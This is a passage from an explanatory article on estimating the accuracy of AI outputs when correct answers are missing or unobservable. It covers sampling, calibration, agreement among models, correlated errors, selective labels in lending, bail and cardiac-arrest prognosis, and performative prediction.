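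An AI judge can look much too good for the same reason. The insurer's judge accepted 9,115 summaries, 280 of them bad, and rejected 885, 420 of them bad. If the handlers read every rejected summary and a random 100 of the accepted ones, they will find about 420 bad summaries among the rejected and 3 in the sample of accepted ones. The judge then seems to have accepted only 3 of 423 bad summaries, a false-positive rate of 0.7%. But the handlers read only about 1 in 91 of the accepted summaries, so the 3 represent roughly 273. The corrected rate is 273 out of 693, or 39%, close to the true 40%.

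Reweighting can't help with outputs that had no chance of selection. Suppose 500 of the claims are in a language that no handler reads. If the other 9,500 summaries are 93.3% accurate, the whole batch is between 88.6% and 93.6% accurate, and reading more of the 9,500 won't narrow that range. A bank has the same problem with the applicants it turns down, because it never sees whether they would have repaid.

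Reweighting also fails when the choice of which summaries to check depended on something nobody recorded. Suppose half of the high-confidence summaries concern simple claims and are 99% accurate, while the other half concern complicated claims and are 95% accurate. If staff pick 100 of these themselves, including 90 simple ones because they are quicker to read, they will accept about 98.6%, and the reweighted figure for the batch will be 94.7%. The insurer could correct this if it knew which claims were simple. Otherwise it has to assume that, within each group it can identify, the summaries people read are as accurate as the ones they didn't. Random selection makes that true on average, but when staff choose, the insurer can't tell from the labels whether it is true.

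### Stated confidence

Measuring accuracy would be cheaper if the system could report its own. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If the insurer knew its system was calibrated, it could average the stated confidences to estimate the accuracy of the batch without reading any of the outputs.

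Checking whether a model is calibrated requires labels. The eight overconfident models that Choi and colleagues tested on questions with pictures overstated their accuracy by amounts ranging from 10.1 points, for Claude Sonnet 5, to almost 60. Without labels, nobody could have used the confidence scores to tell these two cases apart.

Calibration is also a property of groups of outputs. A system that gives each of 10,000 summaries 93% confidence, and is right about 9,300 of them, is well calibrated, but the identical scores don't help reviewers find the 700 or so errors. A poorly calibrated system can still put summaries in a useful order for review. For example, it might give 99% confidence to a group in which 90% of the summaries are right, and 95% to a group in which only 50% are.

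Some developers aim only to put outputs in a useful order for checking. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) describe their company Cleanlab's method for scoring data that a language model has extracted from documents. A second model scores each output using five differently worded prompts, some about the whole document and some about individual fields, and the program averages the scores. People then review the lowest-scoring outputs. Goh and Mueller report that this finds errors better than existing methods on four datasets, which include insurance claims they wrote themselves.

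They also say that it lets companies handle 1–5% of cases by hand while the rest is "reliably" automated. A good ranking doesn't imply that the rest is reliable. In the insurer's batch, 270 bad summaries would remain even if staff read and fixed every low-confidence summary. To find out how many errors received high scores, a company has to check a random sample of high-scoring outputs.

### Checks that can prove an error

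Goh and Mueller illustrate their method with an invoice for $1,530.00 dated 12 February 2024, from which a model extracts the date 2024-02-31 and the amount 1530.50. A reader can tell that the date is wrong without seeing the invoice, because February never has 31 days. But 1530.50 is a possible amount, so the reader has to check the invoice to find that error.

A consistency check compares an output with a rule or with other outputs. An insurer with 10,000 AI summaries of claim files could check that the payments in each summary add up to the stated total, that no repair is dated before the damage, and that two summaries of the same file give the same amount. A failure proves that something is wrong, although the mistake may be in the file. If 150 of the summaries contradict themselves and their files don't, at most 98.5% of the summaries are correct. A summary that passes can still be wrong,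 because an incorrect date may break no rule.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that uses rules about how classes relate to estimate the accuracy of several classifiers (programs that sort items into classes). For example, if two classes exclude each other and the classifiers put an item in both, at least one classifier must be wrong. The method also treats agreement between classifiers as a sign that they are probably right. On four datasets, its estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. The rules alone can only set an upper limit on accuracy, so the method's success also depended on agreement being a good sign of correctness in those datasets.

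One can also ask a model the same question many times. If its most common answer makes up 70% of its attempts, no more than 70% of the attempts can be right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether a model that keeps giving the same answer is usually correct. In a graduate computing course, 53 participants asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models each science or mathematics question 50 times, collecting 265,000 answers in total.

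More consistent answers were more often correct, but the correlations were weak, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, gpt-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. For 28% of the questions put to gpt-4.1, every participant who asked got a confident wrong answer.

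These models date from 2025, and participants wrote their own prompts, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. In Ding's rerun with fixed prompts, gpt-4.1 was also more consistent than the smaller model but no more accurate. In a separate test on 50 questions, gpt-4.1-mini's stated confidence was no better than its consistency at indicating which answers were right.

### Working out accuracy from agreement

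Using several different models seems more promising, because they may not share one model's habits. In fact, if their errors are independent, it is possible to calculate each model's accuracy without a single label. Suppose three AI judges accept or reject the same summaries, and their accuracies are $a$, $b$ and $c$. Judges A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of summaries on which they agree is

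$$g_{AB} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, A and B agree on 0.74 of the summaries, A and C on 0.66, and B and C on 0.62. The insurer can observe these three numbers without knowing which summaries are good. To work backwards, it uses the fact that the formula can also be written as

$$2g_{AB} - 1 = (2a-1)(2b-1)$$

The three agreements give 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 on the left-hand side. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third removes $b$ and $c$:

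$$(2a-1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

So $2a - 1$ is 0.8 and $a$ is 0.9, and the same steps give 0.8 and 0.7 for the others.

This method is related to Dawid and Skene's but simpler, with one accuracy for each judge instead of a separate sensitivity and false-positive rate. Like theirs, it relies on the judges doing better than guessing. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses the same kind of product structure to handle any number of classifiers efficiently.

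Epidemiologists have a version that needs only two tests, used on two populations in which the condition is not equally common. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) adapts it to classifiers under the name "Hui-Walter paradigm". Two judges who see one batch provide too few numbers, as the insurer's two handlers did. If they see the high- and low-confidence summaries as separate groups, they provide six numbers for six unknowns (four error rates and the share of good summaries in each group). This requires each judge's error rates to be the same in both groups.

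Like Dawid and Skene's method, these calculations break down when judges make the same mistakes. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the shares of summaries that A and B get wrong, and $e_{AB}$ is the share that both get wrong, the agreement is

$$g_{AB} = 1 - e_A - e_B + 2e_{AB}$$

This is always true when there are only two possible verdicts. If A's and B's errors are independent, the insurer can replace $e_{AB}$ with $e_A e_B$, but it can't check for independence without labels. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives a formula for the gap between agreement and accuracy. B's agreement with A therefore overstates A's accuracy whenever A shares more than half of B's errors.

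Suppose all three judges are 80% accurate. On one summary in ten, a misleading document leads all three to make the same mistake, and on the rest their mistakes are independent. Each pair then agrees on 82.2% of the summaries, and the formula puts each judge's accuracy at about 90%, because cases that fool everyone produce the same agreement as easy cases that everyone gets right.

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) describes a sign that judges' errors are not independent. On a fixed set of items, each judge's true accuracy is a fraction of whole numbers, such as 372/400. If the formula gives a square root that doesn't simplify to a fraction, as it does here, the judges' errors can't have been exactly independent on those items. But even independent judges rarely have exactly uncorrelated errors on a finite set, so this test can't show whether the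 dependence is large enough to matter.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Several research groups have measured how correlated real models' errors are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on the public leaderboard HELM and 349 on another run by Hugging Face. On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

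Some of these shared errors may be correct answers that were marked wrong. Both leaderboards use questions from the MMLU family, whose answer keys contain mistakes, so two models that correctly answer a wrongly keyed question count as sharing an error. When all twelve of Yue and Vance's models disagreed with the MMLU key, the key was usually wrong. Errors in the key should affect accurate models most, because those models make fewer real mistakes. Tempting wrong options also raise agreement, as they would among students.

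Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. To correct for tempting options, they used the other 36 models to estimate, for each pair, how strongly wrong answers to a question tend to coincide. Shared failures were still more common than expected by chance. They were about half as common, relative to chance, among the pairs whose writing was least alike, as measured with a file-compression program. Comparing models' writing could therefore help an insurer choose a second model, but Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing this way makes a group of models more accurate.

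Another way to express the problem is to ask how many independent judges a panel is worth. If $k$ judges have an average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors, the effective number is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. All nine were right on 290. Even if the nine gave the same wrong answer in all 51 cases, a unanimous verdict was right about 85% of the time, which is useful evidence but far from proof. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors.

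Models can also agree on answers to questions that have no true answer. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Imagination*, had 13 models from 2023 and 2024 write multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist, such as the "Peterson interaction" in physics. Other models chose the writer's "correct" option 54% of the time, against 25% by chance. The rate rose to 86% when the writer had first composed a paragraph about the concept, even though the other models never saw it. Clues in the questions explain part of this agreement. For example, the "correct" option was often the longest in questions written after a paragraph. When the researchers guessed the answers themselves, they matched 35% without the paragraph step and 55% with it, above chance but well below the models.

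The usual way to exploit agreement is a majority vote. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, less than the 90.5% of the best single model. When models failed a question, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. (That figure may be somewhat inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed.)

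Majority voting can help someone without labels, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it doesn't help. They could identify the best model only because they had an answer key. The 15 models scored about 75% on average, and the vote beat that by roughly nine points. An insurer that doesn't know which model is best could reasonably use the vote, but it can't infer from the size of the majority how likely the answer is to be right.

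### Disagreement over real claims

Disagreement supports a firmer conclusion than agreement does, because it sets an upper limit on accuracy however the errors are correlated, as it did with the insurer's two handlers. The same reasoning can be applied to *Beyond Benchmarks*, a July 2026 study from the fact-checking service Lenz. The researchers asked five leading models with web search to rate 1,000 recent claims from the service's users as True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False. All five returned a usable verdict on 997 claims.

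The models were unanimous on 365 claims and disagreed on the other 632, or 63%. On 400 of those, the verdicts were only one step apart, such as True and Mostly True. On the other 232 (23% of all claims), they were at least two steps apart, including 34 on which one model chose True and another False. The models disagreed, for example, on whether slavery is illegal in every country. Krippendorff's alpha, weighted by the size of the gaps, was 0.77.

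No person labelled the claims, so the study can't measure accuracy, but the models' disagreements put an upper limit on it. Assuming each claim has one right verdict, accuracy is highest if the most popular verdict is always right. In that case, 246 claims got one wrong verdict, 274 got two, and the 112 with no majority verdict got at least three each. That makes at least 1,130 wrong verdicts out of 4,985, so the models' average accuracy was at most about 77% and could be far lower.

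That limit depends on treating Mostly True as an error when the right verdict is True. If a verdict one step away is acceptable, disagreement proves an error only when two verdicts are at least three steps apart, because closer verdicts could both be within one step of the right one. Two verdicts were that far apart on 109 claims, or 11%.

Lenz has a commercial interest in showing that people shouldn't rely on a single chatbot. Its headline figure of 63% counts every claim on which even one model was a single step away from the others. But the study publishes the full breakdown and data, so readers can choose a stricter definition.

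The models gave 76% of their answers a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10. The lowest of the five scores was quite informative about whether the models would agree, although confidence is described in the abstract as an unreliable indicator of agreement. When every model gave at least 9, the verdicts were two or more steps apart on 3% of claims, compared with 54% when any model gave 6 or less. The insurer could use a pattern like this to decide which summaries to read first, but it still wouldn't know how many of the confident, unanimous verdicts were wrong.

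### When the inputs change

Now suppose a storm brings in thousands of new claims, and low-confidence summaries rise from 10% to 30% of the total. If each group is as accurate as before, the insurer can change the weights: 0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 60% gives 85.9%. But if the new claims depend on engineers' reports that the system often misreads, accuracy among high-confidence summaries might fall to 85%. The batch would then be 77.5% accurate, while the insurer's calculation would still give 85.9%. Choi and colleagues say that their analysis does not fully model such shifts.

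The other methods are also affected, in different ways:

| Method | What happens when the inputs change |
|---|---|
| Bounds from the old labels | Nobody has checked the new outputs, so their accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100% |
| Old random sample | Still a valid estimate for the old batch, but not for the new one |
| Reweighting by group | Works if only the mix of groups changes, and fails if accuracy within a group changes |
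| Stated confidence | May stay high while accuracy falls |
| Consistency checks | A broken rule still proves an error, but the rules may catch a different share of the errors |
| Agreement between models | Disagreement still proves an error, but the models may share more mistakes on unfamiliar material |

Some evidence supports the row on stated confidence. *Beyond Benchmarks* cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that language models' confidence was fairly well calibrated on familiar kinds of question but less so on new ones.

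A sudden rise in broken rules or disagreements is a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the summaries are accurate, because the models may all be making the same errors on the engineers' reports. Checking a small random sample of the new summaries gives much better evidence. If accuracy has fallen from 93% to 80%, handlers who read 100 of them have about a 97% chance of finding at least 13 bad ones. If accuracy is still 93%, the chance is only about 2%. This test assumes that the handlers recognise the errors and that the system doesn't behave differently when someone is checking.

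## What if the right answer can never be observed?

The insurer can always open another claim file, but a judge can't always check a prediction. When deciding whether to jail a defendant until trial, the judge has to predict whether that person would come back to court if released. If the defendant is released, the court finds out on the day of the hearing, but nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done.

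Records like these have selective labels, meaning that people see the outcome only after one of the possible decisions. The counterfactual outcome is what would have happened after the other decision, such as whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released.

A model trained on these records estimates the risk of a missed hearing only for people like those whom judges released, though its users may think it applies to everyone. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) express this difference in symbols in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Let $Y = 1$ mean that the person misses the hearing, $X$ be the information in the court's database, and $D = 1$ mean that the judge releases them. The court wants to know $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, but the records can only be used to estimate $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$.

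Released defendants can differ a lot from detained ones whose records look the same. Suppose judges usually detain people who have missed hearings before, but release some of them because a relative promises to drive them to the next hearing. That promise isn't recorded in the database. A model trained on this data will learn that people with missed hearings mostly turned up after release, and it will rate the next such person as safe whether or not anyone has offered to drive them.

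*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates two versions of the problem. In the first, the outcome exists but nobody has observed it. For example, a patient whom doctors sent home without a heart test either had a blocked artery or didn't, and a test at the time would have shown which. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links this version to verification bias. In the second, the outcome never occurs. Someone who didn't get a loan has neither repaid it nor defaulted, so the bank has no outcome to find, even if it checks more carefully.

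### The loans that nobody made

Suppose a bank tests an AI system on last year's loan applications, and the system approves 700 applicants. The bank's loan officers had approved 600 of these, of whom 24 defaulted, and refused the other 100.

The bank might report a default rate of 24 out of 600, or 4%, but that leaves out a seventh of the people the system would have lent to. If $d$ of the 100 refused applicants would have defaulted, the rate is

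$$\frac{24 + d}{700}$$

With $d = 0$ this is 3.4%, and with $d = 100$ it is 17.7%. The records are consistent with anything in between.

More data of the same kind doesn't narrow the range. With ten times as many applications, the system would approve 7,000 people, of whom the officers approved 6,000 (with 240 defaults) and refused 1,000. The possible default rate would still range from 3.4% to 17.7%. The width of that range is the share of missing outcomes, as with the insurer's unread summaries, and it stays the same until somebody starts lending to people the officers would refuse.

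Neither end of the range is plausible, because the officers were probably right about some of the 100 and wrong about others. If the bank assumes that refused applicants would have defaulted between one and five times as often as approved ones, $d$ is between 4 and 20, and the range shrinks to 4.0% to 6.3%. This narrower range depends entirely on the assumption, and somebody who thinks ten times is possible would get a wider range from the same records.

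### When a forecast makes itself true

After doctors restart a patient's heart, the patient may lie in a coma in intensive care for days, and the doctors have to judge whether the patient will ever wake. If they see no prospect of that, the family will often agree to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, which seems to confirm the prognosis even if the patient could have woken with continued treatment.

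Suppose 100 patients would each have a 20% chance of waking with continued treatment. If doctors predict that none will wake and withdraw life support from all of them, all 100 die. The records show 100 correct predictions, although about 20 of these patients would have woken. A model trained on the records will give the next such patient no chance, and if doctors withdraw support because of that prediction, it will also be recorded as correct.

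In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They point out that it misleads doctors as well as researchers, because doctors learn to make prognoses from what happened to earlier patients.

The study covered 2,391 patients who were comatose after a cardiac arrest and were treated at one US hospital between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 340 had a poor outcome that doctors observed, either brain death or discharge in an unresponsive state. The other 1,431 died without anyone knowing whether they would have recovered, 867 after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome and 564 from organ failure or another arrest. The researchers included the 564 because doctors may have withheld some treatments from them too.

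The share of patients who had the potential for a good outcome is between 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered, and 86%, if all of them could have. These are the same kind of bounds as the bank's, and Elmer and colleagues consider them too wide to be useful.

The timing of the withdrawals is some reason to worry. Half took place within 76 hours of the arrest and a quarter within 37 hours. Among the patients who recovered, half needed more than 47 hours to wake and a quarter needed more than 91. Some families and doctors therefore decided at a point after the arrest when most of the eventual survivors were still unconscious. The patients who recovered were less ill to begin with, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the others would have woken.

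### Asking experts what would have happened

Nobody could observe the missing outcomes, so Elmer and colleagues asked 38 specialists from several countries to estimate them. The specialists met by video in groups of three or four, for an hour at a time. They reviewed each patient's history, brain scans and brainwave recordings, and could question a presenter who had access to the medical record. Each specialist then privately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing one of seven ranges from "no chance" to "more than 50%". The reviews took 1,032 hours of the specialists' time and produced 4,381 estimates.

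Every expert put the chance at 1% or less for 518 of the 1,431 patients (36%) and above 1% for 227 (16%). For the other 686 (48%), some experts put it above 1% and others did not. Clinicians in an earlier survey considered the 1% threshold relevant to such decisions.

The study's main finding is that for 64% of these patients, at least one expert saw a chance of recovery. This count is generous because it requires only one expert to put the chance at 1%. At a threshold of 10%, at least one expert saw such a chance for 203 patients (14%), and the experts agreed on it for only 18.

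The researchers also tested the experts. They repeated 34 cases at least a year later without telling the experts, who typically chose the same range as before or the one next to it. They also included 30 patients who had recovered, and concealed the outcome. The typical estimate for these patients was above 50%, and the most pessimistic was 25–50%.

The second test is less reassuring than it looks. Many of the 30 patients had probably shown promising signs, and the experts saw information from those patients' whole hospital stays, whereas the records of the patients who died stop earlier. The test also provides little evidence about false hope, because it included nobody who had stayed on life support and failed to wake.

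The experts knew that the 1,431 patients had died. Like other doctors, they had also learned their trade without finding out what would have happened to patients whose support they withdrew. Experts who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than the others, perhaps because they shared their colleagues' pessimism or because they understood the hospital's patients better.

Combining more opinions can't settle this, because the experts may all be too pessimistic for the same reason. Their estimates are good evidence of what informed specialists believe. A hospital can reasonably use them to find cases that deserve a second look, but not to determine whether an AI's output is correct.

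### What changes when models use the estimates

Two studies used these estimates to build and test models that predict recovery. Both took records and expert reviews from the same research programme, but they selected patients slightly differently, so their totals don't match exactly.

In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) had data on 1,026 patients with known outcomes and 1,650 with unknown outcomes. They trained ten models, changing only how they handled the missing outcomes. For seven of these models, the table shows the share of the 1,650 patients whose predicted chance of recovery was at most 1%.

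| What the researchers did about missing outcomes | What this assumes | At most a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Left these patients out | They resemble the patients with known outcomes | 30.1% |
| Left them out, but gave more weight to known patients who resembled them | Every kind of patient sometimes stays on life support, and the records contain everything that swayed the decision | 31.0% |
| Counted them all as unable to recover | Doctors were always right to withdraw support | 52.0% |
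| Copied the outcome of the most similar known patient | The measure of similarity captures what matters for recovery | 23.4% |
| Used all three experts' estimates | Every expert deserves equal weight | 6.7% |
| Used the most optimistic expert's estimate | The optimist is right | 0.6% |
| Used estimates only where all three experts saw at most a 1% chance | Unanimous experts are right | 43.9% |

The ten models performed almost equally well on patients with known outcomes. Each had an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.921 and 0.927. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who recovered above a random patient who didn't. A developer who picked the highest score would in effect be choosing at random between models that would class 1 patient in 170 as beyond recovery and models that would class half that way.

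Some of the spread comes from how the researchers turned the experts' ranges into numbers. They used the top of each range, so "more than 0 but at most 1%" counted as 1%, and a model's average could easily exceed that. But the models also ranked the patients differently. For 323 patients, about one in five, at least one model gave a chance of 1% or less while another gave more than 10%. The model based on the most optimistic expert gave one patient a chance of over 70%, while the model that copied the most similar patient gave less than 5%. For another patient, the second model gave the high chance and the first gave the low one.

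Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, took the next step and scored models against the experts' estimates as well. They had 1,068 patients with known outcomes and 1,429 without. They trained a neural network to reduce

$$L = L_{\text{known}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{j \in U}\left(f(x_j) - \tilde{p}_j\right)^2$$

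$L_{\text{known}}$ is the model's error on patients with known outcomes, $U$ is the set of patients without them, $f(x_j)$ is the model's prediction for patient $j$, and $\tilde{p}_j$ is the average of the experts' estimates. A larger $\lambda$ moves the model's predictions closer to those estimates. A second setting let the researchers give extra weight to the known patients who had bad outcomes, and they increased it together with $\lambda$ for the models in this table.

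| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41.0 points |
| Moderate pull towards the experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12.2 points |
| Strong pull towards the experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5.3 points |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can stay nearly the same even when the probabilities change completely.

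The first model gives patients without known outcomes much higher chances of recovery than the experts did. It learned from a group in which 68% recovered, largely because doctors had kept treating the people who looked likely to recover. The third model's estimates are close to the experts', but for patients whose outcomes are known, its Brier score is 0.407, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving everyone a 50% chance. Even the second model does slightly worse than one that gives every patient the group's average chance of 68%, which would score about 0.218.

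Shen and colleagues present this as a trade-off that developers should choose openly. That seems right, but closeness to the experts is a weaker measure than it appears. Most of the experts' estimates were near zero, so a model can get close to them by predicting a low chance of recovery for everyone. When the researchers trained XGBoost, a standard method, on the experts' average estimates, it ended up 16.4 points from the experts. When they trained it as if none of these patients could have recovered, it ended up 14.0 points away. The same thing happened with the two other standard methods they tried. The strongly pulled network also lowered its predictions for patients whom every expert had given more than a 1% chance, the patients a hospital would most want to find.

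### What it takes to learn more

Every remedy for selective labels requires either assuming something about the missing outcomes or changing who gets which decision. In 2017, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others.

1. Take the applicants whom the most lenient officers approved. The bank knows all of their outcomes.
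2. Have the AI system rank them by risk.
3. Reject the riskiest until the approval rate falls to that of a stricter group of officers.
4. Count the defaults among those who remain, and compare them with the stricter group's defaults.

Suppose a bank randomly assigns 5,000 applicants to a lenient team and another 5,000 to a strict team. The lenient team approves 4,000, of whom 280 default. The strict team approves 3,000, of whom 150 default. The AI system removes the 1,000 applicants it rates riskiest from the lenient team's 4,000, and 90 of the remaining 3,000 defaulted. At the same approval rate, this procedure leads to 90 defaults and the strict team's judgement leads to 150, and the bank observed all of these defaults.

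The comparison is fair only if the two teams receive similar applicants, which random assignment ensures. The 90 defaults also don't measure the AI system alone, because they occur after the lenient team has refused 1,000 people and the system has refused 1,000 more. On its own, the system might approve some of the people the lenient team refused, and their outcomes are unknown. The method also can't be used to assess approval rates above the lenient team's 80%.

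Sometimes even the most lenient decision-maker can't supply the missing outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that in New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so there may be no released defendants of this kind to learn from. For cardiac arrest, the closest equivalent to a lenient team is a country where law or custom rules out the withdrawal of life support. Elmer and colleagues mention studies from such countries, but warn that doctors there may still give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die. Patients also aren't assigned to countries at random.

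A bank can also model the missing outcomes, which lenders call "reject inference". It might train a model on approved applicants, apply it to the 100 refused ones and predict 7 defaults, for an overall rate of 31 out of 700, or 4.4%. This works if the records contain everything relevant that the officers knew. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) states this assumption for its own method. If the officers refused people because of worrying interview answers that nobody wrote down, the true number of defaults among them might be 20, and the bank could not detect the mistake from its data.

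De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest relying on people's decisions where they are nearly unanimous. If staff almost never approve a kind of case, the model treats their decision as the outcome. They tried this on reports to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The method made little difference on the real data, because workers were rarely that certain about not investigating a report.

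On partly artificial data, a model trained only on investigated reports did badly on uninvestigated ones, and testing it only on investigated reports didn't reveal this. But the researchers had constructed the data so that confident workers were always right, an assumption that is in doubt for cardiac arrest.

If the bank won't make such assumptions, it can report the bounds. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does this for cases where a judge may have seen information that the algorithm lacks. It gives single estimates only under stronger assumptions, including that nothing outside the records links the judge's decision to the outcome. Wide bounds can still be enough to decide. If the bank makes money at any default rate below 20%, even the worst case of 17.7% is acceptable. If it breaks even at 10%, the bounds are too wide for it to decide.

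The remaining option is to create the missing outcomes. Suppose the officers regard 60 of the 100 refused applicants as borderline. In the next round, the bank could lend to a random half of similar applicants. If 3 of 30 default, it can estimate that 6 of the original 60 would have defaulted. The other 40 are still unknown, so the system's default rate is between 30 and 70 out of 700, or 4.3% to 10.0%, before allowing for chance in such a small sample. Lending to the 30 applicants has lowered the upper limit by almost 8 points and cost the bank 3 bad loans.

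A bank can accept that cost, though it should also consider what a default does to the borrower. When judges are undecided about a defendant, a court might choose at random between release with and without supervision. But it could hardly jail people by lottery, and no hospital could withdraw life support that way. A hospital could instead wait longer before deciding, which would reveal more outcomes, though some families would go through more days of treatment that turned out to be hopeless.

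### Predictions that change what they predict

When doctors withdraw life support because of a forecast, they determine the outcome. More often, acting on a forecast only makes an outcome more or less likely. Suppose a bank charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, and the higher payments cause some of them to default. In one group of borrowers, the default rate is 5% plus half the rate the bank forecasts.

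If the bank forecasts a 5% default rate, 7.5% of borrowers default. It updates the forecast to 7.5% and raises the interest rate, and 8.75% default. After several more rounds the forecast settles at 10%, where it matches the outcome. An auditor would find the forecast perfectly accurate, although it causes half of the defaults.

Researchers call this performative prediction. If $\theta$ stands for the model and $D(\theta)$ for the mix of people and outcomes that arises once the model is in use, its average error is

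$$\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y) \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\right]$$

where $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the outcome. The model appears twice, because changing it alters both the predictions and the world they are about. Test data from before the model's release therefore can't show how accurate it will be afterwards.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers models that also determine whose outcomes anyone sees. In one example, the model accepts only one type of person, and all of them succeed. If the developer keeps retraining on accepted people alone, the model's one adjustable number rises to the highest value allowed and stays there, because people of the other type never enter the data.

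Acting on a forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicted. A hospital's warning system may raise an alarm about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and quick treatment may stop the patient from becoming seriously ill. The alarm then looks false. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions warning systems that did lead to more treatment, so this effect could make a good system look worse than it is. But it doesn't explain missed cases, because an alarm that never sounded can't have changed anyone's treatment. The paper also cites an evaluation in which a widely used sepsis model failed to identify 67% of the patients who had sepsis.

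### Answers that come after the decision

Other forecasts can be checked, but only when it's too late to use the answer. Suppose a bank uses a new model to approve ten-year loans. After one year, 1% of the borrowers have defaulted. Counting the other 99% as successes could make the model look far better than it turns out to be, because they may still default. By the time the last of these loans ends, the bank will have spent nine more years approving applicants.

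The bank could test the model on loans from ten years ago, if it has the records, but it would have to assume that borrowers and the economy haven't changed much. It could also use missed payments in the first year as a proxy for default. That gives a quick answer, but it won't count people who default later, such as after a rise in interest rates.

The choice of assessment date matters even when the wait is short. The cardiac studies counted patients as recovered if they were conscious but dependent on others when they left hospital, because most such patients improve over the following months. Many other studies class that state as a poor outcome, but they assess patients 90 or 180 days after the arrest. Some patients who were unresponsive at discharge may also have woken later, so a few of the "known" outcomes could be wrong.

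### Should anyone claim accuracy here?

Schoeffer and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't try to predict recovery itself in this situation. Each way of filling in the missing outcomes rests on assumptions that are unverifiable or known to be false, and the choice of method could decide whether a patient lives. A hospital that hears of an AUC of 0.92 will naturally assume it holds for all its patients, though the researchers measured it only on the 38% of study patients whose outcomes they knew.

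They suggest predicting something observable instead, such as how experts judged similar patients in the past or whether experts would be likely to disagree. Such a claim can be audited by showing new cases to experts and comparing their judgments with the prediction. If the experts are too pessimistic, though, an accurate prediction of their opinion will be too pessimistic as well, and a family may well take it as a prognosis.

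Doctors, judges and banks have to decide even when the right answer can't be observed. Liu and colleagues point out that without a risk-assessment tool, a court relies on judges' discretion. Judges' predictions have the same problem of missing outcomes, and refusing to compare them with the tool's leaves the existing practice in place.

Researchers can often compare decisions without knowing any counterfactual outcomes. A court could randomly assign defendants to judges who see the tool's scores and judges who don't, then count how many people each group of judges jails and how many hearings the released defendants miss. If the judges who see the scores jail fewer people and their released defendants miss fewer hearings, the tool improved both outcomes, even though nobody knows what any jailed defendant would have done if released.

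Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial of this general kind at Georgia State University, where data-driven advice to students raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Without random assignment, it is harder to tell whether a tool caused a change. They report that pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67% since the state widely adopted risk assessments, but warn that the effects of such tools are difficult to separate from those of wider reforms.

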